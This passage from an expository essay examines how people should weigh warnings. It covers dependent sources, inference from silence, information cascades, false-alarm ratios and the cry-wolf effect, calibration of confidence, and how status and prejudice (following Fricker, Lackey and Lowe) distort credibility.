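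People may notice that two sources are connected and still fail to take this into account. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, asked 465 people to investigate a warehouse fire. In the scenario, an investigator named Eric examines an oily rag and reports arson. Participants could then choose to hear from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or Jimmy, who hadn't. Most preferred Jimmy, except when both men worked for different companies from Eric and looked at different evidence, when more people thought it made no difference. But when participants read the reports, Jimmy's agreement increased their belief in arson no more than Robert's did. The researchers suggest that their design may explain this, since everyone read Robert's report first and then had to imagine that they hadn't.

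Preferring Jimmy is right when the second investigator agrees with the first. The researchers note that when the two disagree, a dependent source may be better. If Robert has read about the oily rag and still thinks the fire was an accident, he has at least considered Eric's reason, whereas Jimmy may never have heard of the rag.

### When nobody else has said anything

None of the ten other people who work on the hotel's upper floors has mentioned the balcony. The manager may reason that if it were loose, one of them would have told her. Sanford Goldberg, the philosopher who devised the case of Wilma and Fred, used this thought as the title of a 2011 chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*.

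Goldberg sets out five conditions for an inference of this kind, which Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) adopt in slightly condensed form in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*. A source must cover the subject, and must be reliable at finding such things out and reporting them. Enough time must have passed for a report to arrive. The hearer must have heard nothing, and must be someone who would have received any news there was. Pedersen and Kallestrup also endorse the philosopher Axel Gelfert's point that news has to travel beyond whoever first learns it. A housekeeper might tell her supervisor about the balcony at once, but if the supervisor keeps it to himself, the manager's hearing nothing is no reason to think the balcony is safe.

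Silence is stronger evidence against a claim when each person would be more likely to speak up if it were true. If each of the ten would report a loose balcony with probability 0.5, and they decide separately, the chance that all ten stay quiet about one is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If the probability is 0.02, the chance is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If we assume for simplicity that none of them would complain about a sound balcony, the manager's belief should fall from the 20% she reached after the handyman's report to about one in 4,000 in the first case, but only to 17% in the second.

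The probability that a given employee would report a gap can easily be as low as 0.02. That is the result (0.2 × 0.1) if one employee in five ever steps onto that balcony and one in ten of those who saw a gap would risk annoying the manager by mentioning it. Lack of access lowers the first number, while fear and secrecy agreements lower the second. Hearers tend to overestimate both, because a manager who would speak up herself imagines that ten people were on the balcony and that all of them would speak up too.

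She can raise the second number, the chance that an employee who had seen a gap would say so, by asking. If she speaks to each employee in private and promises that nobody will get into trouble, perhaps nine in ten of those who had seen a gap would tell her. The probability that a given employee would report a loose balcony is then 0.18, and if all ten still have nothing to report, her belief that the balcony is loose should fall to about 3%. An employee who has stood on the balcony and says it felt solid gives her stronger evidence than silence does, because that is testimony about the balcony itself.

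Silences can also depend on one another, just as reports can, and ten people who are quiet for the same reason provide little more evidence than one. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the owner has told all ten staff never to discuss the condition of the building. Even if each would otherwise report a loose balcony with probability 0.5, the chance that all of them stay silent about it is about 0.1 instead of 0.001. The manager should then put the chance that the balcony is loose at about 2%, a hundred times higher than if each had decided separately whether to speak.

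Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that when a source would reliably have produced evidence of something if it were there, the lack of evidence is a good reason to believe that it isn't. They think Donald Rumsfeld, a former US Defense Secretary, was wrong to use the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to answer critics who pointed out that nobody had found evidence of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The slogan is good advice only where nobody has looked, or where those who looked couldn't say what they found.

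### How many dismissals can rest on one

Agreement among people who reject a warning needs the same scrutiny as agreement among those who give it. In a 1992 paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how agreement can arise from very little evidence. Suppose people decide one after another, and each can see what earlier people decided but not what they knew. At some point it becomes reasonable for each newcomer to ignore their own information and follow the others, which is called an information cascade.

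Suppose the geologist who fears a landslide takes her warning to ten officials in turn. Each starts 45% confident that she is right and makes a private check that gives the correct answer 70% of the time. Each heeds the warning if, after considering everything, he thinks it is more likely true than false.

The first official's check comes out against her, so he dismisses the warning. The second official's check comes out in her favour, but he knows that the first man's must have come out against her, and since the two checks are equally good, they cancel out. That leaves him at 45%, so he dismisses the warning. The third official can't learn anything from the second man's decision, which would have been the same whatever the second man's check had shown. He is therefore in the same position as the second man, and he and the other seven all dismiss the warning whatever their own checks show.

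If the slope is about to slide, there is a 30% chance that the first check will be wrong and set this off. If the ten officials had compared their checks instead, the chance that most of them were wrong would have been about 5%. None of the officials is lazy or prejudiced, and each makes the best decision he can with what he knows.

The ten dismissals rest on a single check, so the geologist still has about a 26% chance of being right. Ten independent checks against her would have left a chance of only about one in 6,000. Someone who later hears that ten officials examined the warning and rejected it may assume there were ten checks and think the matter is closed. Richard Clarke describes decision makers who respond to an expert by asking who else agrees. Here they would get a misleading answer, and by acting on it they would add another dismissal to the list.

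Such a cascade is easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. If the second official had said, "I'm dismissing this, but my own check supported her", the third would have known that the evidence so far was evenly balanced, and his own check would have decided the matter for him. Someone who hears several dismissals can therefore ask each person what he found, and whether he found it before or after he learned what the others had decided.

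## How past false alarms and stated confidence affect trust

A village beside a river pays a watchman to ring a bell when he thinks the river will flood that night. The river floods on one night in a thousand. Nine out of ten times he rings the bell, there is no flood, and the villagers complain that he is nearly always wrong.

They are right about that, but they can still learn a lot from his bell. Before he rings, the odds of a flood are 1 to 999, and afterwards they are 1 to 9, so each warning raises the odds 111-fold, compared with 24-fold for the handyman's report about the balcony. Someone whose warnings come true much more often can be much less informative. If it rains on 40% of days, and a man's forecasts of rain come true half the time, each forecast raises the odds of rain only 1.5-fold.

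The villagers are looking at the watchman's false-alarm ratio, which is the share of his warnings that prove false. His false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful nights on which he rings anyway. In 10,000 nights there will be about ten floods. If he rings before five of them and on 45 other nights, his false-alarm ratio is 45 out of 50, or 90%, but his false-alarm rate is 45 out of 9,990, or about 0.45%. The ratio is high mainly because floods are rare. How much a warning should raise the villagers' belief in a flood depends on how much more often he rings before a flood (50% of the time) than on other nights (0.45%). Dividing the first figure by the second gives the factor of 111.

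The villagers can therefore expect nine wasted nights on the hill for each useful one, but they are still right to go every time if the loss they would avoid in a flood is more than ten times the trouble of going.

A run of false alarms is also weaker evidence against a watchman than it feels. Suppose the watchman retires, and the villagers think his replacement is equally likely to be as good as he was, which means right one time in ten, or to be ringing at random. The new man's first ten warnings are all false. A good watchman would have a run that bad about 35% of the time, and a random one about 99% of the time, so there is still about a 26% chance that the new man is good. His next warning should therefore raise the chance of a flood to 2.7%, 27 times the usual figure. If that warning comes true, the chance that he is good jumps to 97% despite the ten false alarms, because floods are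 so rare that a good watchman's warning is a hundred times more likely to be right than a random one.

The number of false alarms is not enough to judge a record of warnings, because a flood watchman could raise fewer of them by waiting until the water reached the bridge. He would then miss more floods and give less notice of the others, though his skill at reading the river would be unchanged. American tornado forecasters have made a similar trade-off. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that their skill had not changed in recent years, but that they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning".

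### Whether people stop listening

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy repeatedly lies that a wolf has come, and nobody responds when a real one arrives. The farmers had reason to doubt his sincerity. Most false alarms are honest, however, and researchers who study the "cry wolf" effect mostly want to know whether these also make people stop responding.

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms through a series of laboratory experiments that began with a simple threat and gradually added complications. He concluded that a few false alarms can leave people less prepared for the next danger. A laboratory threat differs from a real storm, though, because people facing a storm have to weigh the drawbacks of taking precautions.

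*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) built that cost into an experiment, which *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes in detail. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights, and the analysis covered 354 students. Each night they could salt the roads for $1,000, or not salt and pay a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Most of them had advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before the program recommended salt. Every version had 18 freezing nights, so we can calculate from the counts how many freezes each program missed and how much it would have cost to follow its advice every night.

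| The program recommended salt when the chance of a freeze was at least | Recommendations | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost of always obeying | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 |

Trust rose as false alarms fell, as the fable would suggest. But the most trusted program was also the most expensive to follow, because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Despite this trust, participants made the choices it recommended only about as often as people who had received no advice. Across the programs, decisions were worst with the most false alarms, improved as the threshold rose to 30%, and worsened slightly above that.

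These effects were small. When LeClerc compared the 20% and 30% programs directly among participants who saw no probabilities, he found no reliable difference in trust, obedience or the quality of decisions. Telling participants the chance of a freeze helped more. With the 20% program, it reduced the average expected cost of a night's decision from about $1,050 to $991, and participants followed the advice more often. They could see that the program might recommend salting when the chance of a freeze was only 25%, so a mild night didn't show that the program had been wrong.

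Other experiments in LeClerc's dissertation suggest that people can lose trust quickly. In one, nearly 60% of the program's recommendations to salt were false alarms, and participants followed its advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it, even though obeying it was the best policy. In another, participants who began with a run of inaccurate forecasts didn't regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

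Outside the laboratory, Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes that struck different parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004. Using a statistical model, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio (roughly, the difference between a typical place and one with noticeably more false alarms) went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. These are real casualties, but the evidence is indirect because Simmons and Sutter didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning. Places with many false alarms might also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier there.

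Forecasters issued timely and accurate warnings before a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011. But the weather service later found that frequent sirens had desensitised residents, which apparently made the warnings less effective, The Christian Science Monitor reported. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note from the UCL Warning Research Centre, similarly concludes that warnings of hazards with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective over time at getting people to act early.

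Surveys of the public give different results. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of a total of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither the false-alarm ratio in a resident's county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether the resident would take shelter or protect themselves in other ways. People who thought that false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves, which is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. In the hurricane studies that LeClerc reviews, some residents give earlier false alarms as a reason for staying put, but most people who have evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again.

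### Why the studies disagree

A false-alarm ratio can change people's trust only if they have some idea what it is. In the salting experiment, participants received 60 warnings and learned within seconds whether each had been right. Residents in the surveys had no such feedback, and Lim and colleagues found that their estimates of the local ratio did not correlate with the real one. Residents also thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are. This lack of knowledge would help explain why the real ratio doesn't predict what people do.

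People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false by the forecasters' definition, but a family that hears of a tornado ten miles away may think the warning was justified and they were lucky. Drivers seem to make similar allowances. In a study that LeClerc cites, those who could tell what had set off a false alarm were more tolerant of it. A watchman who explains after a false alarm that the river rose two feet before the rain stopped upstream may therefore keep more trust than one who says nothing.

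The reversed result may arise because someone who takes shelter at every warning loses half an hour to each false alarm, and so has more reason to remember it than someone who doesn't take shelter. Taking shelter would then make people think that false alarms are common, rather than the other way round. A survey that asks about both at once can't distinguish these explanations.

The surveys are harder to reconcile with the deaths. False alarms may affect only a small minority of people, too few to change a survey's results but enough to add to a death toll. Alternatively, the places with more false alarms may have been more dangerous for some other reason. The experiments show that false alarms can reduce trust when people see the outcomes and bear the consequences of the mistakes. The field studies give much less support to the idea that a community stops listening when its warners are often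 wrong.

Officials who believe in a strong cry-wolf effect can cause harm. *'Deaf Ears'* (Mackie, 2016) describes how emergency agencies may delay a warning or play down the danger because they worry that the public will tire of the message. In an experiment reported in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), a leader had private information about a joint investment and could advise followers to put money in. Leaders passed up chances to give potentially profitable advice in order to keep their credibility for later. Someone with few false alarms on record may therefore have kept quiet about real dangers.

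### Confidence and calibration

The watchman's reputation is partly the result of using a bell, which gave him no way to show how sure he was. If he had said each time that there was a one in ten chance of a flood, five floods in 50 warnings would have matched his prediction. He would have been well calibrated, meaning that his stated confidence matched how often he was right. But a person can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who said every night that there was a one in a thousand chance of a flood could also be perfectly calibrated, yet the villagers would learn nothing from him about which nights were more dangerous.

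People usually don't know how well a reporter's confidence matches their accuracy, and until they find out, they tend to favour confidence. Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested what happens when a confident witness makes a mistake. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript, in which the key witness was either certain or unsure. When the witness made no visible error, students found the certain one more credible. In other versions, the witness said a thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim reported, and students found the certain witness less credible than the unsure one.

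In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible.

It makes sense to lose more trust in a witness who was wrong but certain than in one who was wrong but unsure. A witness who said "I think so" had already allowed for being wrong, so a hearer learns little from the mistake. A mistake by a witness who said "I'm certain" shows that the witness's certainty is less reliable than it seemed, which casts doubt on everything else the witness was certain about. Adults seem to reason this way, and young children don't. In four experiments, *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that children aged five and six considered an informant's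 confidence and accuracy, but only adults also considered whether the two matched.

Listeners also forgive a confident error if the speaker had good reason to be confident. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments with opposing witnesses that credibility depends on whether a source was justified in believing what he or she said. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) supports this and adds the opposite case. In one of its examples, a witness confidently identifies the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin. Another witness confidently identifies the right passenger, but security footage shows that the witness couldn't have seen the man's face. In the paper's experiments, confident speakers who were wrong kept their listeners' trust if they had strong evidence, while those who were right lost trust if their evidence was weak. So people can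 judge a warning that didn't come true partly by asking what the reporter knew at the time.

In all these experiments, researchers told participants about the speaker's errors. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that confidence sways hearers much more when they have to find the errors themselves. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, heard an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their guess. They believed the adviser had seen full-length pictures. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure of their estimates and hesitant ones 30% sure, and either kind of adviser could be accurate or inaccurate.

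In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. On a five-point credibility scale, they gave confident, accurate advisers an average of 4.00 and hesitant, accurate ones 3.67. The order reversed for inaccurate advisers, with confident ones averaging 2.23 and hesitant ones 2.84. Accuracy also determined how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimate, while confidence made no clear difference.

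A second study divided 377 people into three groups. The first group received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, and the results were much like those of the first study. The second group got no feedback and couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. They moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate but only 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's. The third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket, half the most they could earn from a photograph. They too moved further towards confident advisers, and they bought feedback an average of 0.63 times out of five when the adviser was confident, compared with 1.58 times when the adviser was hesitant.

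Most warnings of rare dangers resemble the conditions without free feedback, because the outcome may be years away and checking costs money. A reporter who claims to be certain will probably persuade more people than one who gives a one in ten chance, even if one in ten is what the evidence supports. If the danger then fails to appear, the confident reporter will lose more trust. But a reporter may not need to be believed at once, because a hesitant warning may still lead to the desired inspection if hearers respond by checking it, as some of these participants did. However, the participants had to make an estimate for every photograph, whereas someone who receives a hesitant warning can easily ignore it.

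### When a record misleads

Suppose an engineer warns the owners of ten bridges that their bridges will fail within a year unless repaired, and she is right about three. If the owners all ignore her, three bridges collapse and her record is three out of ten. If they all make the repairs, none collapses and she seems to have been wrong ten times. Her record looks worse the more owners heed her, which may make it harder for her to persuade the next one.

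The weather studies largely avoid this problem because taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado and salting a road doesn't keep the night from freezing. Researchers can therefore count false alarms without asking what would have happened if nobody had acted. Someone judging a warning about a bridge, a medicine or a machine often does have to ask, because the people who received the warning may have removed the danger.

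A bad forecaster can exploit this by claiming that he prevented every disaster that didn't happen. The owners can test such a claim by finding out what the repair crews saw. The engineer's warning is more credible if they found cracked girders than if they found sound ones. The owners can also check how similar bridges fared without repairs, and whether the work could have prevented a collapse. If the crew only repainted the railings and the bridge is still standing after a year, she was wrong about that bridge. The test is stronger if she wrote down beforehand what she expected the crews to find.

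Some dangers are too rare for anyone to have built a record of successful warnings. Even the watchman, whose warnings raise the odds of danger 111-fold, would need to give 22 of them to have a 90% chance of being right at least once. He rings about once every 200 nights, so that would take twelve years. Nobody can have a record of successful warnings about something that has never happened, like the collapse of a particular dam. A hearer who judges by plausibility instead may be misled by her own prior, as Ruth was.

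The person giving the warning may still have some kind of record. A caretaker who has walked along the dam every morning for twenty years without raising an alarm has a very low false-alarm rate, so his first alarm is more significant than one from a man who complains every week. His record doesn't show that he would notice a dangerous crack, since a caretaker who never looked down would have the same one. However, he may have made smaller predictions that somebody can check, such as that water would start to seep through the east side by spring.

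People also use someone's record on one subject to judge what he or she says about another. In the second experiment by Tenney and her colleagues, a mistake about the witness's morning changed how readers judged his or her account of the accident. That can be reasonable, because a person who is too sure about one thing may be too sure about others. Sincerity and care probably also carry over between subjects, but knowledge mostly doesn't. If the watchman correctly predicts a flood and then announces that the grain in the village store is poisonous, the villagers have good reason to think he is sincere, but no reason yet to think he knows anything about grain. They should ask whether he has been inside the store.

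## How status and prejudice change who is believed

The hotel manager trusted her new handyman at 70% because he came with a decent reference. Without one, she would have had to judge him by signs such as his overalls, job title, age and accent. People use such signs to guess how competent a stranger is, and the guess strongly affects what they believe. Suppose the other figures stay the same (a 1% prior, and a 10% chance that an unreliable person would name this balcony anyway). His report should then leave her 66% sure that the balcony is unsafe if she trusts him at 95%, but only 5% sure at 30%. A prejudice that lowers her trust from 70% to 50% halves her estimate, from 20% to 10%, and she may still feel that she has given him a fair hearing.

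### How a group decides whom to listen to

The sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed status characteristics theory to explain why groups listen to some members more than others before anyone has shown what they can do. A status characteristic is a difference between people that affects how much others esteem them and how competent others expect them to be. Specific characteristics, such as a qualification in structural engineering, create expectations about a narrow range of tasks. Diffuse characteristics, including gender, race and class, lead people to expect those with the higher status to be better at things in general.

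Suppose a surgeon, two nurses and a porter have to work out why patients on a ward keep falling ill. According to the theory, a difference between them starts to matter when it sets members of the group apart or when they think it is relevant to the task. They then apply their existing expectations of each other to the new task unless something shows that the difference is irrelevant. Berger and his colleagues call this the burden-of-proof process. Here, the group would assume that the surgeon is good at tracing infections unless someone showed otherwise.

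If members differ in several ways, the group combines the signs into a rough ranking of expected competence. Each further sign pointing the same way adds less than the one before. Members ask those near the top for their views more often, rate their remarks more highly and give way to them in disagreements. So if the porter notices that all the sick patients drank from the same water jug, he is less likely than the surgeon to mention it, and the others are less likely to follow it up if he does.

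Researchers use a standard experiment to test whether people give way when someone disagrees with them. Two people who can't see each other judge which of two patterns contains more white, a question with no clear answer. Each then hears that the other disagreed and makes a final choice. The disagreements are made up, so they contain no information about the patterns. The researchers count how often each person sticks to the original answer. The theory predicts that people will do so less often when they think their partner has higher status.

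### When status is a good guide

A reporter's rank is useful evidence when people of higher rank are right more often about the subject and the hearer has nothing better to go on. Suppose 60% of the hotel's senior staff have learned to inspect balconies, compared with 30% of the junior staff, and that 90% of people with this training are reliable, compared with 20% of those without it. If the manager knows only a reporter's rank, she should put the chance that the reporter is reliable at 62% for a senior employee and 41% for a junior one. She should then be 15% sure that the balcony is unsafe if a senior employee reports it, and 7% sure if a junior one does.

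But if she asks and learns that the reporter has had the training, she should be 48% sure whatever the reporter's rank. That answer changes her estimate more than rank did. Rank mattered only as a sign of training, so it adds nothing once she knows about the training.

Rank can also mislead people about who knows more. The hotel's owner outranks everybody, but a cleaner who sweeps the balcony each morning is more likely to have noticed a gap. People also often trust a good sign of reliability more than they should. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes an overworked family doctor whose patients ask him questions that call for a specialist. Being a doctor makes him more reliable than his patients on medicine, but they give him more credibility on these questions than he deserves, and he can't easily correct them without damaging their confidence in him.

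### Whose contributions get credit

Howell, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Who Gets Credit for Input?*, studied 693 employees in 89 units of credit unions. Among employees who reported speaking up equally often, supervisors were more likely to credit those who belonged to the ethnic majority, worked full time or were central to the informal network of colleagues. Some lower-status groups spoke up more, but this didn't make up for the difference. The credit also fed into performance ratings a year later.

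Some of this may be innocent, because part-time employees are in the building less and their supervisors have fewer chances to hear them. That explains the difference between ethnic groups less convincingly, although the suggestions may have differed in quality as well as number. The study also measured credit for speaking up rather than belief in a warning, but a supervisor can't believe a warning she never registered.

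*The Social Consequences of Voice* (McClean, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compares how teammates respond when someone offers ideas for improvement and when someone raises concerns about harmful practices. The researchers followed all 36 West Point teams in a military skills competition and also ran an experiment. Men who offered ideas gained status among their teammates, which made them more likely to emerge as leaders. Kyle Emich, one of the researchers, says in a Newswise press release that women who offered ideas got no more respect than women who didn't speak up, and he calls the difference among the West Point cadets "immense".

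Raising concerns didn't lead to leadership in this way, so these results don't suggest that men gain status by giving warnings. Any effect on warnings is more likely to be indirect. If a man and a woman have both spent a year offering good ideas, he may have more standing when each first reports a danger.

Medical records come closer to measuring belief, because doctors write down what patients tell them and can show doubt in how they phrase it. "She reports that the pain began on Monday" commits the doctor to less than "the pain began on Monday". In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach and her colleagues looked for such language in notes from an outpatient clinic at a university hospital. Notes about Black patients contained more phrases that presented the patient's history as hearsay, more quotations from the patient and more words expressing doubt than notes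 about white patients. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern among patients on hospital wards.

Each of these markers is ambiguous on its own. A doctor may quote a patient to preserve an exact description, for example, so it's hard to say that any particular doctor disbelieved a patient. A difference between groups across many notes is stronger evidence, particularly when it appears in all three markers, but the notes don't show whether the patients' accounts were equally accurate or whether the doubt changed their treatment.

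Other differences in doctors' language have less to do with belief. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* analysed 1.8 million critical care notes and found that doctors focused more on emotion when writing about women than about men, and paid less attention to the negative experiences of Black and Asian patients than to those of white patients. A doctor may write less about a patient's pain because they doubt it or because they never asked about it.

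### Fricker's account of testimonial injustice

None of these studies can show whether a hearer who gives someone too little credibility has also done something wrong. Fricker's argument that some of these hearers have done wrong goes roughly as follows.

1. Hearers often have to judge quickly whether a stranger is competent and sincere, and they use stereotypes to do it. A stereotype is a widely held association between a group and some attribute. It may be accurate, and using it isn't wrong in itself.
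2. A hearer ought to give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence supports.
3. Some stereotypes are prejudices. People hold on to them in spite of evidence against them, and in the worst cases they do so from a morally bad motive, such as contempt for the group.
4. When a hearer has a prejudice about a speaker's social identity, it can lower the speaker's credibility below what the evidence supports. The hearer may then miss something true.
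5. Being able to give other people knowledge is part of what makes someone a full participant in a community. A hearer who disbelieves someone out of prejudice therefore wrongs that person as a knower.

Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. Tom Robinson, a young Black man, is accused of raping a white woman, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat Ewell led with the left fist, and that Robinson's left arm has been useless since a childhood accident. The all-white jury convicts him. Fricker stresses that the jurors really believe he is guilty. If they had convicted him while thinking he was innocent, that would have been terrible, but it would not have been a failure to believe him.

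Another of her examples, closer to an ordinary warning, comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, in which Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He probably means to be kind. McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, reports the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus's observation that the father believes many of the things Marge tells him. He rejects only what she concludes from them. A hearer can therefore trust someone as a witness without trusting her to work out what the evidence means.

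Fricker does not think that every credibility deficit is an injustice. She imagines a philosopher who specialises in ethics and meets a man whom a university website lists under medical sciences. The philosopher assumes he is a medic and gives little weight to his opinion on a question in ethics, but he is a medical ethicist. The mistake is innocent, and Fricker says that even if it came from a careless web search, it would be stupid but not unjust.

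She also distinguishes injustices by how much of a person's life they affect. If a journal's referees are prejudiced against a research method, scientists who use it suffer what she calls an incidental injustice. It may ruin their careers but probably won't affect how a court or a bank treats them. The prejudice against Tom Robinson is systematic because it affects him in work, education and the law as well as in the witness box.

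Fricker thinks that shared images of women or working-class people can influence hearers who would reject those stereotypes if asked. This makes her account hard to test in a single case, because neither the hearer's denial nor the speaker's suspicion is enough to show why the speaker was disbelieved. Such prejudice is easier to detect by comparing many cases, or by changing the speaker's apparent identity while keeping the words the same.

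### Giving someone else too much credibility

Fricker says a hearer has an obvious duty to match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence. Lackey, in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, argues that a hearer can do this and still treat the speaker unjustly. She imagines male scientists who correctly rate their female colleagues as highly reliable but, out of sexism, always rate themselves higher, so they never accept what the women tell them.

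The same thing can happen when a hearer overrates another speaker. After the handyman's report, the manager is 20% sure that the balcony is unsafe. The contractor who built it tells her that it is sound. Suppose a reliable contractor would say this only if it were true, and an unreliable one would say it regardless. If the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that he is reliable, her belief that the balcony is unsafe should fall to 11%. If his firm's grand offices lead her to put that chance at 95%, her belief will fall to 1%. She has then in effect dismissed the handyman's warning, even though she judged his reliability correctly.

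Fricker anticipated part of this argument. In her view, someone who gets too much credibility usually benefits, and no single instance wrongs him. She allows one exception, a man whom constant flattery since childhood has made too arrogant to learn. She also thinks that credibility, unlike money, isn't scarce, so a hearer can give one person more of it without taking any from another.

Lackey replies that credibility does become scarce when two people contradict each other and one must be lying. She describes a woman who told police that her sister's fiancé had raped her. The police charged the woman with making a false report and her sister with obstructing justice, but later dropped the charges and admitted mistakes. Lackey argues that the police could charge the sisters with deceit only because they had accepted the man's account. She acknowledges that most disagreements aren't like this.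 If two people disagree about whether a restaurant is open, a hearer can think that both are generally trustworthy and that one has made a mistake.

A follower of Fricker could answer that the manager's duty to follow the evidence also covers how she rates the contractor, so it already forbids her to overrate him. That seems right, but this answer doesn't cover hearers who overrate themselves, since they aren't speakers in the exchange. The harm is also still hard to find, because an investigator who looked only at how the manager rated the handyman would conclude that she had treated him fairly.

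Experts can also receive too much credibility. Lackey takes an example from the legal scholar Deborah Tuerkheimer's work on shaken baby syndrome. Doctors used to testify that only violent shaking could cause a baby to have brain swelling, bleeding around the brain and bleeding in the retina together. In 1996, a court tried a carer named Audrey Edmunds for the death of a baby. She maintained her innocence throughout, and no witness claimed to have seen her shake the child. The court convicted her on the medical testimony and sentenced her to eighteen years in prison. From 2001, research began to show that infections and other illnesses could produce the same three signs.

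Lackey objects that the doctors' word outweighed all the evidence on the other side, however much there was. She does not say that juries should have ignored the doctors. A juror with no medical training could hardly have known that the theory was wrong, but could have noticed that the whole case depended on a single inference, and that the doctors' agreement about it wasn't independent if they had all learned it from the same textbooks.

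Lackey also cites an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, in which white participants compared a Black and a white college applicant. One had better grades and the other a better aptitude test score, so they were about equally qualified. Participants who scored relatively high on a measure of prejudice gave more weight to whichever credential favoured the white applicant. Someone who dismisses a warning can do the same, faulting a professor for never having worked in a factory and a factory worker for having no degree. Each criticism sounds reasonable, so the bias shows only when someone compares them. A hearer can guard against this bias by deciding which credentials matter before she learns who has them.

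### Prejudice against what a speaker says

Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, argues that Fricker misread part of her own main example. At the trial, Tom Robinson says that he did odd jobs for Mayella Ewell without pay because he felt sorry for her. Fricker thinks this admission destroys whatever trust the jurors had in him. Lowe thinks it mostly makes his story implausible to them, because they believe a Black man would not pity a white woman or help her for nothing. Ewell seems to understand this, since she falsely says she offered him a nickel. The lie doesn't bear directly on his guilt, but it makes her story fit what the jurors already believe.

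Lowe calls this content prejudice, building on work by Emmalon Davis, Robin Dembroff and Dennis Whitcomb. It can harm speakers who face no prejudice themselves. In *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, Dorian says that the woman he loves is a genius. Lord Henry has nothing against Dorian as a witness, but he dismisses the claim by replying that no woman is a genius.

In the earlier calculation, prejudice against the reporter lowers r, the chance that they are reliable, while prejudice against the content lowers h, the prior probability of the claim. Suppose a tenant tells a council official that his landlord has disconnected the smoke alarms. On a fair view, the prior is 10%, the tenant is 70% likely to be reliable, and an unreliable tenant would make this claim 10% of the time. But the official looks down on tenants in that district, so he thinks this one is only 40% likely to be reliable. He also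 thinks landlords are respectable, so he puts the prior at 1%.

| The official's prejudices | How likely he thinks it is that the alarms are disconnected |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Against the tenant only | 46% |
| Against the claim only | 20% |
| Against both | 7% |

A training course that removed only the official's prejudice against tenants would raise his estimate from 7% to 20%, which is still much too low. Lowe's main argument is that a hearer who overcomes only his prejudice against the speaker will often still commit testimonial injustice, because the injustice can also come from prejudice against what is said, and people who face the first prejudice often face the second.

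The premise about frequency is the weakest. Lowe admits that how often the two prejudices occur together is an empirical question he can't answer precisely. He expects them to overlap because each tends to create the other. If people in power believe something false about a group, its members will keep denying it. Their denials will seem implausible, and the whole group will get a reputation for dishonesty. The handyman lost the manager's trust in a similar way, although she had no prejudice against him.

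A low prior isn't always a prejudice. Hume's Indian prince disbelieved travellers' reports of frost, but he had nothing against the travellers. Lowe counts a judgement as content prejudice only if a prejudice distorts it. It may be hard to tell whether an official doubts the tenant because complaints of this sort have usually proved false, or because he can't imagine a landlord behaving badly. One test is whether he changes his mind as confirmed cases accumulate.

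Lowe thinks the remedy is to criticise the ideology behind both prejudices, by which he means the system of ideas and attitudes about how society should be organised. His model is the campaign against slavery in the United States. White readers doubted both the Black people who wrote slave narratives and the cruelty they described, but gradually became more receptive. That took decades, and Lowe only sketches how to do it. The official can check the smoke alarm much sooner, by going to the flat and pressing the test button.

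### When the statistics support the discount

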